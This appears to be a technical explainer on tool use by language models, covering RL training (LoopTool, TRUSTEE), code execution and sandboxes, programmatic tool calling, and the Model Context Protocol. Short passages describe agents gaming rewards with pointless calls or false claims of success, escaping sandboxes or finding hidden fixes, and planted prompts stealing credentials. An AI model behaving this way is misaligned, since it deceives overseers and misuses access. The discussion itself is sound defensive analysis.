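Suppose the user asks for the current temperature in Paris, and the model makes four attempts. The first and fourth call the weather tool with Paris and earn a reward of 1. The second calls it with London, the third guesses without calling it, and both earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first and fourth attempts and lowers it for the other two.

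If only the first attempt had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would get an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

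A complete attempt also contains text that the model didn't write. Suppose the model writes 40 tokens of reasoning and a search query, the search engine returns 500 tokens, and the model writes a 30-token answer. Training should adjust the probabilities of only the 70 tokens that the model wrote. If the search results counted too, they would outnumber the model's own tokens by about seven to one, and a successful attempt would train the model to produce search results itself rather than get them from the search engine. The software therefore leaves the search results out of the loss but keeps them in the context, so the model still learns how to respond to them.

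Hu and colleagues describe two well-known examples of this work in their survey. Search-R1 applies reinforcement learning to a model that alternates between reasoning and searching, and they report that this led to more effective searching than imitation alone. ReTool uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which problems need a tool and which it can solve from what it knows, and this reduced unnecessary calls. Recorded examples can't easily teach this, because the right choice depends on what the particular model knows.

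#### LoopTool

Reinforcement learning still needs suitable tasks, and a fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the training data after every round to match what the model still got wrong.

They started with about 28,000 calls from simulated conversations and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 18,304 of them. Each training example covers a single call. The context includes the earlier conversation and any tool results, so the model generates only its reasoning and its next call. The reward is 1 if the call matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

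After each round, the model answers every example again. When its call differs from the reference answer, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the two and decides which is wrong. If the reference answer is wrong, the model's call replaces it. If both are wrong, the example is dropped. Qwen3-32B then writes up to four variations on each of the model's mistakes and each corrected example, keeping the difficulty but changing the setting. The next round also includes examples that the model got right with low confidence and some that it hasn't seen. The second round included 1,919 mistakes and corrected examples, 6,566 variations, 4,187 low-confidence examples and 5,632 unseen ones.

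After four rounds, the student model's score on a 2025 edition of the Berkeley test had risen from 66.34% to 74.93%. The largest gain was in conversations with several turns, where accuracy rose from 33.00% to 50.88%. The teacher model, Qwen3-32B, which had written and judged the training data, scored 69.25%. A student can outperform its teacher because choosing the better of two calls is easier than writing the right call unaided, and because the student also learns from its own attempts.

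The model scored 71.20% after the first round and 73.00% after the second. Most of the second round's gain came from correcting the reference answers. Without the corrections, the model reached only 71.30%, because it was penalised for correct calls and the variations repeated the errors. The extra training did little harm elsewhere, lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 0.35 points and raising its score on a programming test by 3.84.

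Smaller models benefited less. A version with 0.6 billion parameters gained 0.70 points in the second round, compared with 1.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues explain that a larger model finds correct calls sooner when it experiments. This is consistent with the training method, since the model learns nothing from a group in which all four attempts fail.

### Simulated users and tools

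LoopTool's model practises one call at a time, with the rest of the conversation already written. To practise a whole task, a model needs tools that respond to whatever it does and a user who answers its questions. Real services are hard to use for this because they are slow, cost money and sometimes break, and a half-trained model could place thousands of real orders.

One solution is to write artificial environments as software, complete with databases. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that do this, EnvScaler and AWM. Both rely on expensive commercial models to write the code. Their tasks also stay the same once written, so a task can be too easy for one model and too hard for another. Another project, Simia-RL, uses a language model to generate the tools' responses but still needs an existing set of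 tasks.

TRUSTEE simulates both the tools and the user with Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a few graphics processors. The tools are only names and descriptions from the ToolLLM collection, with no working services behind them. For each task, Qwen3-8B receives up to ten tools and generates a user, the user's goal, an opening message and a list of the tools the task should require. The model in training, called the agent, then attempts the task several times. Qwen3-8B writes a plausible result for each tool call the agent makes and a reply to each message it sends the user. At the end of each attempt, Qwen3-8B assigns the whole conversation a reward of 1, 0 or −1.

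Task difficulty adjusts to the agent's performance on a scale from about 1 to 100. It goes up by 3 when the average reward in a batch is above 0.5 and down by 3 when the average is below 0. Harder tasks have more tools, longer conversations, vaguer requests, less detailed instructions and a stricter judge. At first the agent only has to achieve the user's goal, but later it must also use the expected tools correctly, invent nothing, avoid redundant attempts and work efficiently.

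Tang and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to use a weather tool from made-up weather reports. It needs to learn to choose the tool, give it the right city and date, and report what comes back, and it can learn all this even if the reports are false. They cite ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on simulated results. A simulator with 7 billion parameters worked about as well as a real search engine, and one with 14 billion could do better. The argument is weaker for tools that change something. If a simulated shop accepts an order and then reports that no order exists, the agent trains on a contradiction that a real shop would rarely produce.

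Tang and colleagues argue that an 8-billion-parameter model can teach another model of the same size, or even a copy of itself, because the simulator has more information than the agent. The simulator is given the user's goal and the expected tools from the start, while the agent has to work them out from the conversation. Checking an attempt against a known goal is easier than achieving the goal. This explanation is reasonable, but the extra information doesn't protect against mistakes that both copies share. If Qwen3-8B is wrong about what a tool does, the tasks, results and rewards it writes will all reflect the error.

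TRUSTEE most improved a version of Qwen3-8B that had not been trained to follow instructions. The model scored higher with TRUSTEE than with any other method tested on five of six groups of tests. On conversations with several turns, its score rose from 0 to 7.88%, thirteen times that of the next-best method. Models that could already use tools usually improved too, but by less. Simulation therefore seems to be a way to teach basic tool use with few resources, but the evidence that it can produce an expert is weaker.

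### Calling too often or too rarely

Every training method affects how readily a model calls tools, and how often it should call them depends on the task. The Toolformer paper adjusted this after training. Normally, a model opens a call only if the opening token is its most likely next token. Under that rule, the model called a tool for 8.5% of the questions in the WebQS dataset and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it scored without tools. When it could open a call whenever the opening token was among the ten most likely, it called a tool for every question and scored 26.3%.

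Making more calls improved Toolformer's results on average, but it became somewhat worse at choosing when to call a tool. On T-REx, it called a tool for 40.3% of the statements under the normal rule. It completed 44.3% of the remaining statements correctly, compared with 34.9% of the whole set when it had no tools, so it had tended to call tools for the harder statements. Under the looser rule, it called a tool for 98.1% of the statements and completed only 22.5% of the rest correctly.

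The Berkeley test includes requests for which none of the available functions is relevant, so the correct response is to make no call. In the June 2024 scores that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 2.08% of these right, so it nearly always called a function. Mistral Small got 99.58% right but matched the expected answer on only 2% of the simplest requests that did need a call, so it was probably making very few calls at all. A high score on the irrelevant requests therefore shows good judgment only if the model also makes calls when they are needed. The score depends on the model's settings as well as its training. Mistral Large scored 84.17% when it could decide whether to call a function and 0% in a mode that forced it to call one.

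After LoopTool's training, its model's accuracy at declining irrelevant functions rose from 79.08% to 87.67%, but its accuracy at recognising relevant ones fell from 77.78% to 61.11%. The training may have made the model slightly too cautious, but the second test appears to have only 18 questions, since all its published scores are multiples of one eighteenth. If so, the fall amounts to three questions, which is too few to establish that the model had become reluctant to call tools.

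Reinforcement learning can encourage needless calls because every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model makes five searches, only one of them useful, and then answers correctly, training makes all five more likely. Hu and colleagues mention TRICE, which tries to strengthen only the steps that contributed to the right answer.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each call, but the penalty has to be the right size. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from memory and 95% with a search. If a correct answer earns 1 and each search subtracts 0.2, the average reward is 0.80 without searching and 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 with it. Training will teach the model to stop searching, even though searching would prevent 15 errors in every 100 questions.

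TRUSTEE instead encourages tool calls by giving the agent a negative reward if it makes none in the entire conversation. Tang and colleagues added this rule to keep training stable, and it makes sense for their tasks, which all require between one and three calls. But the agent never earns a reward for answering a simple question directly, so an agent trained with this method alone is likely to call tools too often.

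A model can also exploit the reward under a rule of this kind, scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, an agent could avoid the penalty by making one pointless call. Matching against a reference answer, as in LoopTool, is harder to exploit because the tool and arguments have to be right. However, it penalises a different call that would have worked just as well, and it can't score a long task that has many acceptable solutions.

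For such tasks, researchers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict the score a person would give, or use a general language model as a judge. WebGPT used an early reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and TRUSTEE uses a language model as a judge. Both methods can reward false claims. If the scoring model is given only the final message, an agent that falsely claims to have sent an email gets the same reward as one that sent it. The scoring model also needs the record of calls and results, and for a real tool, checking whether the email is in the outbox is safer still.

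A judge's ordinary errors also affect training. Qin and colleagues found that their ChatGPT judge agreed with people 87.1% of the time about whether an attempt had succeeded. Suppose such a judge wrongly accepts the call for London in the Paris example. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. Training then reinforces the call for the wrong city as much as each of the two correct calls.

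## Running code that the model writes

Unlike a weather tool, which can only look up the weather, a code interpreter accepts a whole program as its argument. A single call can therefore do a calculation, repeat it a thousand times, take different steps depending on the result, and call other tools. Lambert describes code execution as "the most general tool of all". His example is a request for π to 50 digits. A model that recites the digits from memory may get one wrong, but it can write a short program for the interpreter to calculate them.

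### Reasoning in code, arithmetic in Python

In 2022, people usually had language models solve maths problems through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps in plain language and does the arithmetic itself. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write the steps as Python instead and used an interpreter to do the arithmetic. Their prompt contained a few worked examples, including one in which Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. Its solution includes the line `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost`. The prompt leaves out the $8 she has left, because the model only has to write the program.

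With Codex as the model, PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 65.6% for chain-of-thought prompting. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, PAL solved 61.2% and chain of thought 23.1%. The researchers compared 25 of the chain-of-thought solutions to the altered questions with those for the originals, and in 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic.

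Another experiment tested whether writing code helps without running it. When Codex wrote a program and predicted the output itself, without an interpreter, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K, little better than the 19.7% it solved when it answered immediately. Running the code therefore mattered far more than the code format. The advantage of running code over reasoning in plain language was smaller when the model made 40 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer (80.4% against 78.0%). An older model that was weak at programming did better in plain language.

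*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same month with nearly the same method. Chen, Ma and colleagues point out that if a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. A Python loop does all 50 exactly. Their programs could also pass equations to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's plain-language solutions raised its GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%, while having Codex write programs raised it to 71.6%.

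The average gain over chain of thought was about 12 percentage points. It was largest on questions about company finances, which involve numbers in the millions. On FinQA, one such set, Codex rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4 gained less, rising from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA and from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K.

An interpreter can't correct a program that starts with the wrong numbers. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another set of financial questions. In 47% the model had put the wrong values into its variables, in 33% it had set up the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had made both mistakes. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that the test had marked wrong.

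Variable names also mattered, although Python would run the same program with any names. Replacing meaningful names with letters such as `a` and `b` lowered the GSM8K score from 71.6% to 60.2%. The model uses its earlier lines to write the next one, and `bagel_cost` indicates what a value represents more clearly than `c` does.

### Code compared with JSON

PAL ran one program at the end and took its output as the answer. In CodeAct, the model writes each action as Python, including calls to other tools, and reads the output before writing the next. This combines ViperGPT's use of programs with ReAct's alternation between acting and reading results. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared CodeAct with calls written in JSON and in a fixed text format, using 17 models.

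The main test had 82 hand-written tasks, such as planning a trip, that usually needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, completed 74.4% of them with Python, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python and 7.6 with JSON. A Python program can look up a price in every city with one loop, while the other formats need a separate action for each city.

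Python was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. Several of those results mean little, because none of the eight open models completed more than 16% of the tasks in any format. Claude Instant did better with JSON, completing 31.7% of the tasks compared with 20.7% in Python. The test stopped each attempt after ten turns, which puts formats that need a turn for every call at a disadvantage, so part of GPT-4's gap between formats may come from attempts that ran out of turns.

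A second test, in which each request needed only one call, helps explain the gain. The same GPT-4 model scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with Python. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies behind closed models had trained them to write JSON. Since GPT-4 wasn't better at writing individual calls in Python, its gain on the longer tasks probably came from combining calls in one program.

### What happens when the code runs

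The simplest harness starts a fresh interpreter for each call and discards it afterwards. Many agents instead use a session, which keeps variables in memory between calls. The model might load a table of sales as `sales` in its first call. In the next call it can print the first few rows with `sales.head()`, and once it has read the column names, it can calculate an average in a later call. The table stays in the interpreter, and only what the program prints goes into the context.

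The harness captures the printed output and any error messages separately, along with a return code, which is zero if the program finished normally. In an example from Anthropic's guide to its code execution tool, a program uses a variable that doesn't exist. The output is empty, the return code is 1, and the error message is "NameError: name 'undefined_variable' is not defined". Python normally adds a traceback, which gives the line where the program failed. The model receives all this and can write a corrected version. Wang and colleagues point out that most software already produces such messages for human programmers, so nobody has to write them for the model.

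A program that averages the wrong column gives no error message for the model to act on. Rerunning a repaired program can also repeat actions that were already completed, just as retrying a payment can. For example, a script that should pay 20 invoices might crash on the thirteenth. If the model fixes the error and runs the script again from the start, the script pays the first 12 invoices twice unless it has kept a record of its payments.

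Anthropic saves the state of an idle session after about five minutes and lets the application restore it for up to 30 days after its creation. When a program calls other tools, each piece of Python has 90 seconds to finish. According to Anthropic, the only change in one 2026 version of the tool was to add this limit to the description that Claude reads. A model that doesn't know about the limit has no reason to divide a slow job into shorter ones.

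### What a sandbox isolates

Chen and colleagues realised that code from a language model could delete files, so they let their programs import only approved modules. This excluded `os`, Python's module for working with files and processes. They describe the restriction as a brute-force approach that works reasonably well for maths but might get in the way of other tasks.

A sandbox limits what code can reach, whatever the code is written to do. The sandbox has its own files, so a program that deletes every file it finds can't delete the user's documents. It can block network connections or allow only certain addresses. The code can't read or stop other programs on the same computer, and limits on time and memory end a program that loops forever or tries to load a file too large for the machine.

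Developers can build sandboxes in several ways. A container has its own files and processes but shares the core of the host's operating system with other containers. A micro virtual machine runs its own copy of that core, which gives stronger separation. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses isolates, which are separate environments for running JavaScript inside one program. *Code Mode*, a September 2025 Cloudflare post by Varda and Pai, explains that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes of memory. Cloudflare can therefore create a new one for each piece of code and throw it away afterwards.

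These differences matter when developers run many sandboxes. Lambert reports that the developers of Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, created more than 51 million sandboxes while training it. Some sat idle up to 98% of the time while the model was writing, so the developers used micro virtual machines whose state they could save in 133 milliseconds.

A sandbox doesn't keep a model away from the files inside it. When NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model to fix software bugs, it blocked access to GitHub, where the official fixes were published. According to Lambert, it also had to delete later versions of the code from the project files, because the model could have found the fixes there. Sandboxes may also have flaws, and agents have escaped from some.

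Credentials are a harder problem because the task may require them. For example, an agent that corrects addresses in a customer database needs a key in the sandbox that can change records, and the sandbox has to let the program's requests through. If the key also permits deletion, a faulty program can delete every customer record without escaping the sandbox. The program could also send the key to someone else if any route out of the sandbox is open.

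Cloudflare's design guards against key theft by never giving the code the keys or general internet access. Instead, the code gets an object for each connected service, with functions it can call. A supervising program outside the sandbox receives each call, adds the key and forwards the request. Varda and Pai claim that the model therefore can't write code that leaks a key, which seems right as long as no service returns one in its results. But the code can still use every permission the key carries. To protect the customers, the developer would have to leave out the delete function, issue a key with fewer permissions, or have the supervising program check each request.

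### Calling tools from a program

The same arrangement lets a program use tools unrelated to computation. Varda and Pai convert the schemas of tools available to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared data types. The model then has a single tool, which runs code that calls these functions.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a similar method, using the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales record. With ordinary calls, the transcript enters the context as the first tool's result, and the model must write it all out again as an argument to the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens and make copying errors more likely. A program written by the model can instead store the transcript in a variable and pass it to the second tool. The harness can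 also replace names and email addresses with placeholders before the model reads any output, then restore the real ones when the program sends the data to the next tool.

Later that month Anthropic added the method to its developer service under the name programmatic tool calling. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the developer marks certain tools as callable from code, and the service turns each one into a Python function. When Claude's program calls one of these functions, it pauses, and the service sends an ordinary tool call to the developer's application. The application's result goes to the program, not to the model. When the program ends, only its printed output enters the model's context.

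#### Twenty expense records

Suppose a manager wants the total of 20 employees' expenses, and each record is 2,000 tokens long. If the model fetches them with ordinary calls, all 40,000 tokens enter the context, and the model has to add up hundreds of amounts by predicting digits. It could instead write this:

```python
total = 0
for person in team:
    for item in get_expenses(person, "Q3"):
        total += item["amount"]
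print(f"Third-quarter total: ${total:,.2f}")
```

The program reads all 20 records and returns one line. The figures in the table are based on a starting context of 2,000 tokens, which includes the list of employees, and a total of 200 tokens for the program and its output.

| Method | Runs of the model | Context at the end | Tokens read over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 21 | 42,000 | 462,000 |
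| All 20 calls in one turn | 2 | 42,000 | 44,000 |
| A program | 2 | 2,200 | 4,200 |

The saving is more than 90% even against 20 calls written together, and Python does the addition exactly. But as in VisProg, the model writes the program without seeing the data. If one employee claimed in euros, or the accounts list a refund as a positive amount, the program adds that amount to the rest. A model reading the records might have noticed the problem. The model writing the program can reduce this risk by printing one record before writing the loop, which uses about 2,000 tokens. Anthropic also advises developers to describe exactly what each tool returns.

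#### How large are the savings?

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell the method. Anthropic reports that programmatic calling cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose slightly on two tests, from 25.6% to 28.5% and from 46.5% to 51.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks. The reduction in tokens is much smaller than in the expense example, presumably because a model doing research has to read much of what it finds. The Chinese edition of a later guide, Anthropic's *编程式工具调用* ("Programmatic tool calling"), reports an average improvement of 11% on tests of web research, with 24% fewer input tokens.

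Anthropic's most striking figure, a cut from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes instead from storing tool descriptions as files that the agent opens only when it needs them. Anthropic doesn't describe a test that produced this figure. The analyst site AIMultiple gets the same 150,000 by multiplying 1,000 tools by 150 tokens each, so the figure looks like an estimate for an agent with an unusually large collection of tools.

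AIMultiple also compared the two methods, but with only two types of query and one model, GPT-4.1, which is too little to estimate how much other agents would save. The CodeAct experiment is better independent evidence that programs can reduce the number of turns, though it used models from 2023 and didn't report tokens. Cloudflare's explanation, by Varda and Pai, is that models write code better than tool calls because they have trained on far more of it. The CodeAct experiment casts some doubt on this, because GPT-4 was already better at single calls in JSON than in code. Companies have also trained their models heavily on tool calls since then. The saving in tokens doesn't depend on that explanation, since data that never enters the context uses no tokens there.

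Cloudflare has since taken the idea further with a server that offers the model only two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, instead of a separate tool for each operation (InfoQ, 2026). Carey writes in *Code Mode*, a later post on the company's blog, that this makes an entire API available for about 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare says CodeAct inspired its software package, which it still labels experimental. Coding agents often don't need any of this because they can already run programs from the command line. Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he had stopped using MCP with such agents because command-line programs did the same job more effectively.

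A program is little help when the model needs to read everything, as when the manager asks which of 20 complaints sounds most upset. Anthropic also advises against the method for single calls and short results, where the extra step adds more work than it saves.

### Checking a program before it runs

A person asked to approve `delete_file("draft.txt")` can tell what will happen, but a program that deletes every file older than 30 days is harder to judge because the list of files doesn't exist until the program runs. If the model gets one character wrong and reverses the comparison, the program deletes the recent files and keeps the old ones. One click on "approve" could then authorize a hundred mistaken deletions.

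Small errors of meaning are easy to miss, even in a short, tidy program. In an example from Anthropic, a program looks for employees who have exceeded their travel budget. It adds up every item that the expenses tool returns and compares the sum with the travel limit. That works if the tool returns only travel costs. If it also returns a new laptop, the program will count the laptop as travel spending and may wrongly list the employee who bought it as over budget.

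*Code execution with MCP* (2025), a post on the security weblog mbgsec, questions why an agent should run new code immediately. It suggests that programs written by a model could be reviewed first, and that agents could then use the approved ones freely within set limits. This would suit Anthropic's suggestion that agents save working programs as functions for later use, since one review would cover many runs. It would be too slow for short programs that an agent writes once and discards, such as the one for the expense total.

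A harness can also check actions while the program runs. In Anthropic's system, each tool call still goes to the developer's application, with a field marking it as coming from code. In Cloudflare's, each call passes through the supervising program. Either one could hold a payment until a person approves it, although a program that makes 20 payments would need 20 approvals. Anthropic recommends making a tool callable from code if it is safe to repeat or if its calls can run independently. A developer could therefore let programs read expense records freely but leave refunds as separate calls that a person approves one at a time.

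## Connecting models to outside services

A developer can write the schemas by hand for an agent with ten tools that all belong to one company. This becomes impractical when users want the same agent to read files held by one company, make bookings through another and update records at a third. Each service needs a description the model can read, an address where the harness can send calls, and proof that the user has allowed those calls.

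### ChatGPT plugins

In March 2023 OpenAI left part of this work to the companies that ran the services. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists twelve initial partners, including Expedia, Slack and Wolfram. To make a plugin, a company documented its API in OpenAPI, an existing format for describing web services. It also wrote a short manifest file that linked to the documentation and included separate descriptions for people and for the model.

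Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT placed the documentation for those plugins in the model's context so that the model could write calls to the services behind them. A company could therefore add a tool to ChatGPT without waiting for OpenAI to write code for it. But users had to guess in advance which tools the conversation would need, and at first plugins worked only in ChatGPT. OpenAI expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to models, and was working on an early attempt at one.

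OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or misuse the information they received. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, which fetch pages, so the model could read websites but not submit forms. The company acknowledged that this reduced the risk but did not remove it.

### Gorilla and invented APIs

Putting all the documentation in the context works for a few plugins but not for thousands. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested an alternative in which software searches a collection of documentation and gives the model only the best match. The collection covered 1,645 APIs, each a line of code that loads a published machine learning model from Torch Hub, TensorFlow Hub or Hugging Face. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each API, none of which named it.

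They also measured how often models made up an API. Software parsed each answer and looked for a matching call in the collection. If nothing matched, the model had invented the API. When they asked GPT-4 for a Torch Hub model to transcribe recorded speech, for example, it proposed one that didn't exist.

The table gives GPT-4's results on Torch Hub. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. GPT-Index used an OpenAI model for the search.

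| Documentation in the prompt | Right API | Real but wrong API | Invented API |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 24.7% | 36.6% |
| BM25's top result | 35.5% | 53.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-Index's top result | 59.1% | 39.8% | 1.1% |
| The correct document | 66.1% | 33.3% | 0.5% |

With BM25 search, GPT-4 invented far fewer APIs but chose the right one slightly less often, because the search often returned the wrong document and GPT-4 used the API described there. Calling the wrong API may be worse than calling an invented one, because the invented call fails immediately while the wrong one may run and return a plausible result.

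Giving GPT-4 the correct document reduced the share of made-up APIs in its TensorFlow Hub answers from 78.7% to 38.0%. With the correct document, GPT-3.5 made up only 0.3% of its APIs.

Gorilla was LLaMA-7B, a small open model, further trained on these requests. Without documentation, it chose the right API 59.1% of the time on Torch Hub and 83.8% on TensorFlow Hub. It invented an API 7.0% and 5.4% of the time, respectively. Patil and colleagues made their test set by holding back some pairs of requests and APIs, so Gorilla had probably seen most of the same APIs in training with different requests. Its lead over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle services that are new to it.

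A second version of Gorilla was trained with the correct documentation in the prompt and learned to rely on it. When the researchers edited a document to name a newer model, Gorilla's call changed to match. But its accuracy then depended on the search finding the right document. On Hugging Face, it chose correctly 91.3% of the time when given the right document and 17.0% when given the top result from BM25, a keyword search method.

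### How the Model Context Protocol works

The standard that caught on was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released in November 2024. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic. According to the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, developers had been building a custom connection for each new data source. Connecting 20 applications to 50 services this way could take 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 70.

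The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on a machine belonging to the service. For each server, the host creates a client, which communicates only with that server. The language model never contacts a server directly, so a company can write one server for hosts that use different models.

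#### One exchange

Suppose a railway company runs a server with a single tool. The messages below are invented, but they follow the format in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification. The client first requests a list of tools:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

The server replies with a schema for each tool:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
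  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "next_train",
    "description": "Finds the next train between two stations",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "origin": {"type": "string"},
        "destination": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["origin", "destination"]
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}}
```

The last two fields let the client reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and share it between users. The host combines this list with those from its other servers and puts the schemas in the model's context. Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so the specification recommends adding something to the names to tell them apart.

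The user now asks for the next train from Leeds to York, and the model writes an ordinary tool call. The host finds the server that offers `next_train`, and the client sends it this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "next_train",
            "arguments": {"origin": "Leeds", "destination": "York"}}}
```

The server looks up the timetable and returns the result:

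```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "14:08 from platform 15"}],
  "isError": false
}}
```

The host adds the text to the context, and the model writes its answer. Each reply has the same `id` as its request. Real requests also contain a `_meta` field, left out here, which gives the protocol version and the features the client supports.

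If the call names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which the host may or may not show the model. If the arguments are unsuitable, the server returns a normal result with `isError` set to true, which the host should pass to the model. In the specification's example, the error message rejects a departure date in the past and includes today's date.

A server can also pause a call to get input from the user. It returns `input_required` with a question, such as whether to delete three files, and the client sends the original call again with the answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

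The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that hosts show the arguments before sending them. It doesn't require either, so a host can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking.

#### Authorisation

A server that provides public information, such as train times, can accept requests from anyone, but one that opens private files must check whose files the host is allowed to read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for this, an existing standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password.

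A protected MCP server publishes the address of an authorisation server, where the host sends the user to sign in and approve access. The authorisation server then gives the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token (unrelated to the tokens a model reads). The client attaches the access token to each request, and the MCP server checks it before answering. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, stresses that the MCP server doesn't issue these tokens itself. According to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, the tokens are short-lived and each works with only one MCP server, so a token stolen from a calendar service shouldn't give access to the user's files.

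The Model Context Protocol (MCP) included OAuth before its July 2026 revision. The June 2025 specification required protected servers to publish the location of their authorisation servers, and the November 2025 specification required those authorisation servers to use OAuth 2.1. The Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026) lists several stricter rules added in July 2026. When a reply identifies the authorisation server that issued it, the client must now check that identity before using the authorisation code. This guards against an attacker tricking the client into sending one server's code to another. The client also must not reuse its own login credentials with a different authorisation server.

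A valid pass shows that the user gave the host access, not that the user wanted a particular call. Many servers may not require a pass, because authorisation is optional in MCP. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites an April 2026 scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet. The figure doesn't show how many lacked protection.

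### From desktop programs to a stateless protocol

The first version of MCP was mainly for programs on the user's own computer. Willison (2024), in a note also titled *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, describes how Claude Desktop started each server as a separate process and exchanged messages with it directly. Remote servers followed, and other companies adopted the protocol. MCP's December 2025 announcement reports that it had more than 10,000 active servers and was supported by applications including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

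According to the same announcement, Anthropic was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund. The move made it easier for Anthropic's competitors to depend on the protocol. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of the technical design.

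The software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had about 97 million downloads a month in December 2025. By July 2026 the figure was close to half a billion, according to the protocol's release post (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts it at over 400 million. These figures don't count users, since automated systems may download the same package every time they rebuild a program. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says in the release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month, which is better evidence of use.

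The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol changed how remote servers keep track of clients. Previously, according to the protocol's post on the release candidate (2026), a client first sent an `initialize` message and received a session number, which it had to include in every later request. A busy service runs copies of its server on many machines, but the number worked only on the machine that issued it. The company running the service therefore had to keep sending each client back to the same machine or give all the machines access to a shared record of sessions.

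The new version removes both the opening message and the session number. Each request contains everything needed to process it, so any machine can respond. Programmers call this a stateless protocol. Ordinary web equipment can spread the requests across machines without any special support for MCP.

Some tools still need to remember earlier calls. For a shopping basket, the server can return an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` when the model calls `create_basket`, and the model includes it when it later calls `add_item`. The maintainers report, without giving measurements, that this often works better than sessions hidden from the model, because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. Visual ChatGPT used the same method for pictures. The weakness in both cases is that the model has to copy the right identifier each time.

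It also raises a security problem. Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, points out that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can steal or replace an identifier, and describes a stolen one as a valid credential. That is only true if the server accepts the identifier from anyone. The specification advises servers with sign-in to check on every call whether the user may use that basket. For servers without sign-in, the identifier is the only protection, and the specification recommends making it hard to guess and letting it expire. Since these are recommendations and not requirements, Kale's warning is fair for carelessly built servers.

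Programs that depended on sessions had to change. To make later changes less disruptive, the maintainers promised to wait at least twelve months after declaring a feature obsolete before removing it.

### Finding one tool among thousands

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to connect another server, but each server adds its tool schemas to the context. According to the protocol's guide for client developers, hundreds of tools can take up most of the context before the model has read the user's message. Long lists of tools also slow the model and make its choices less accurate.

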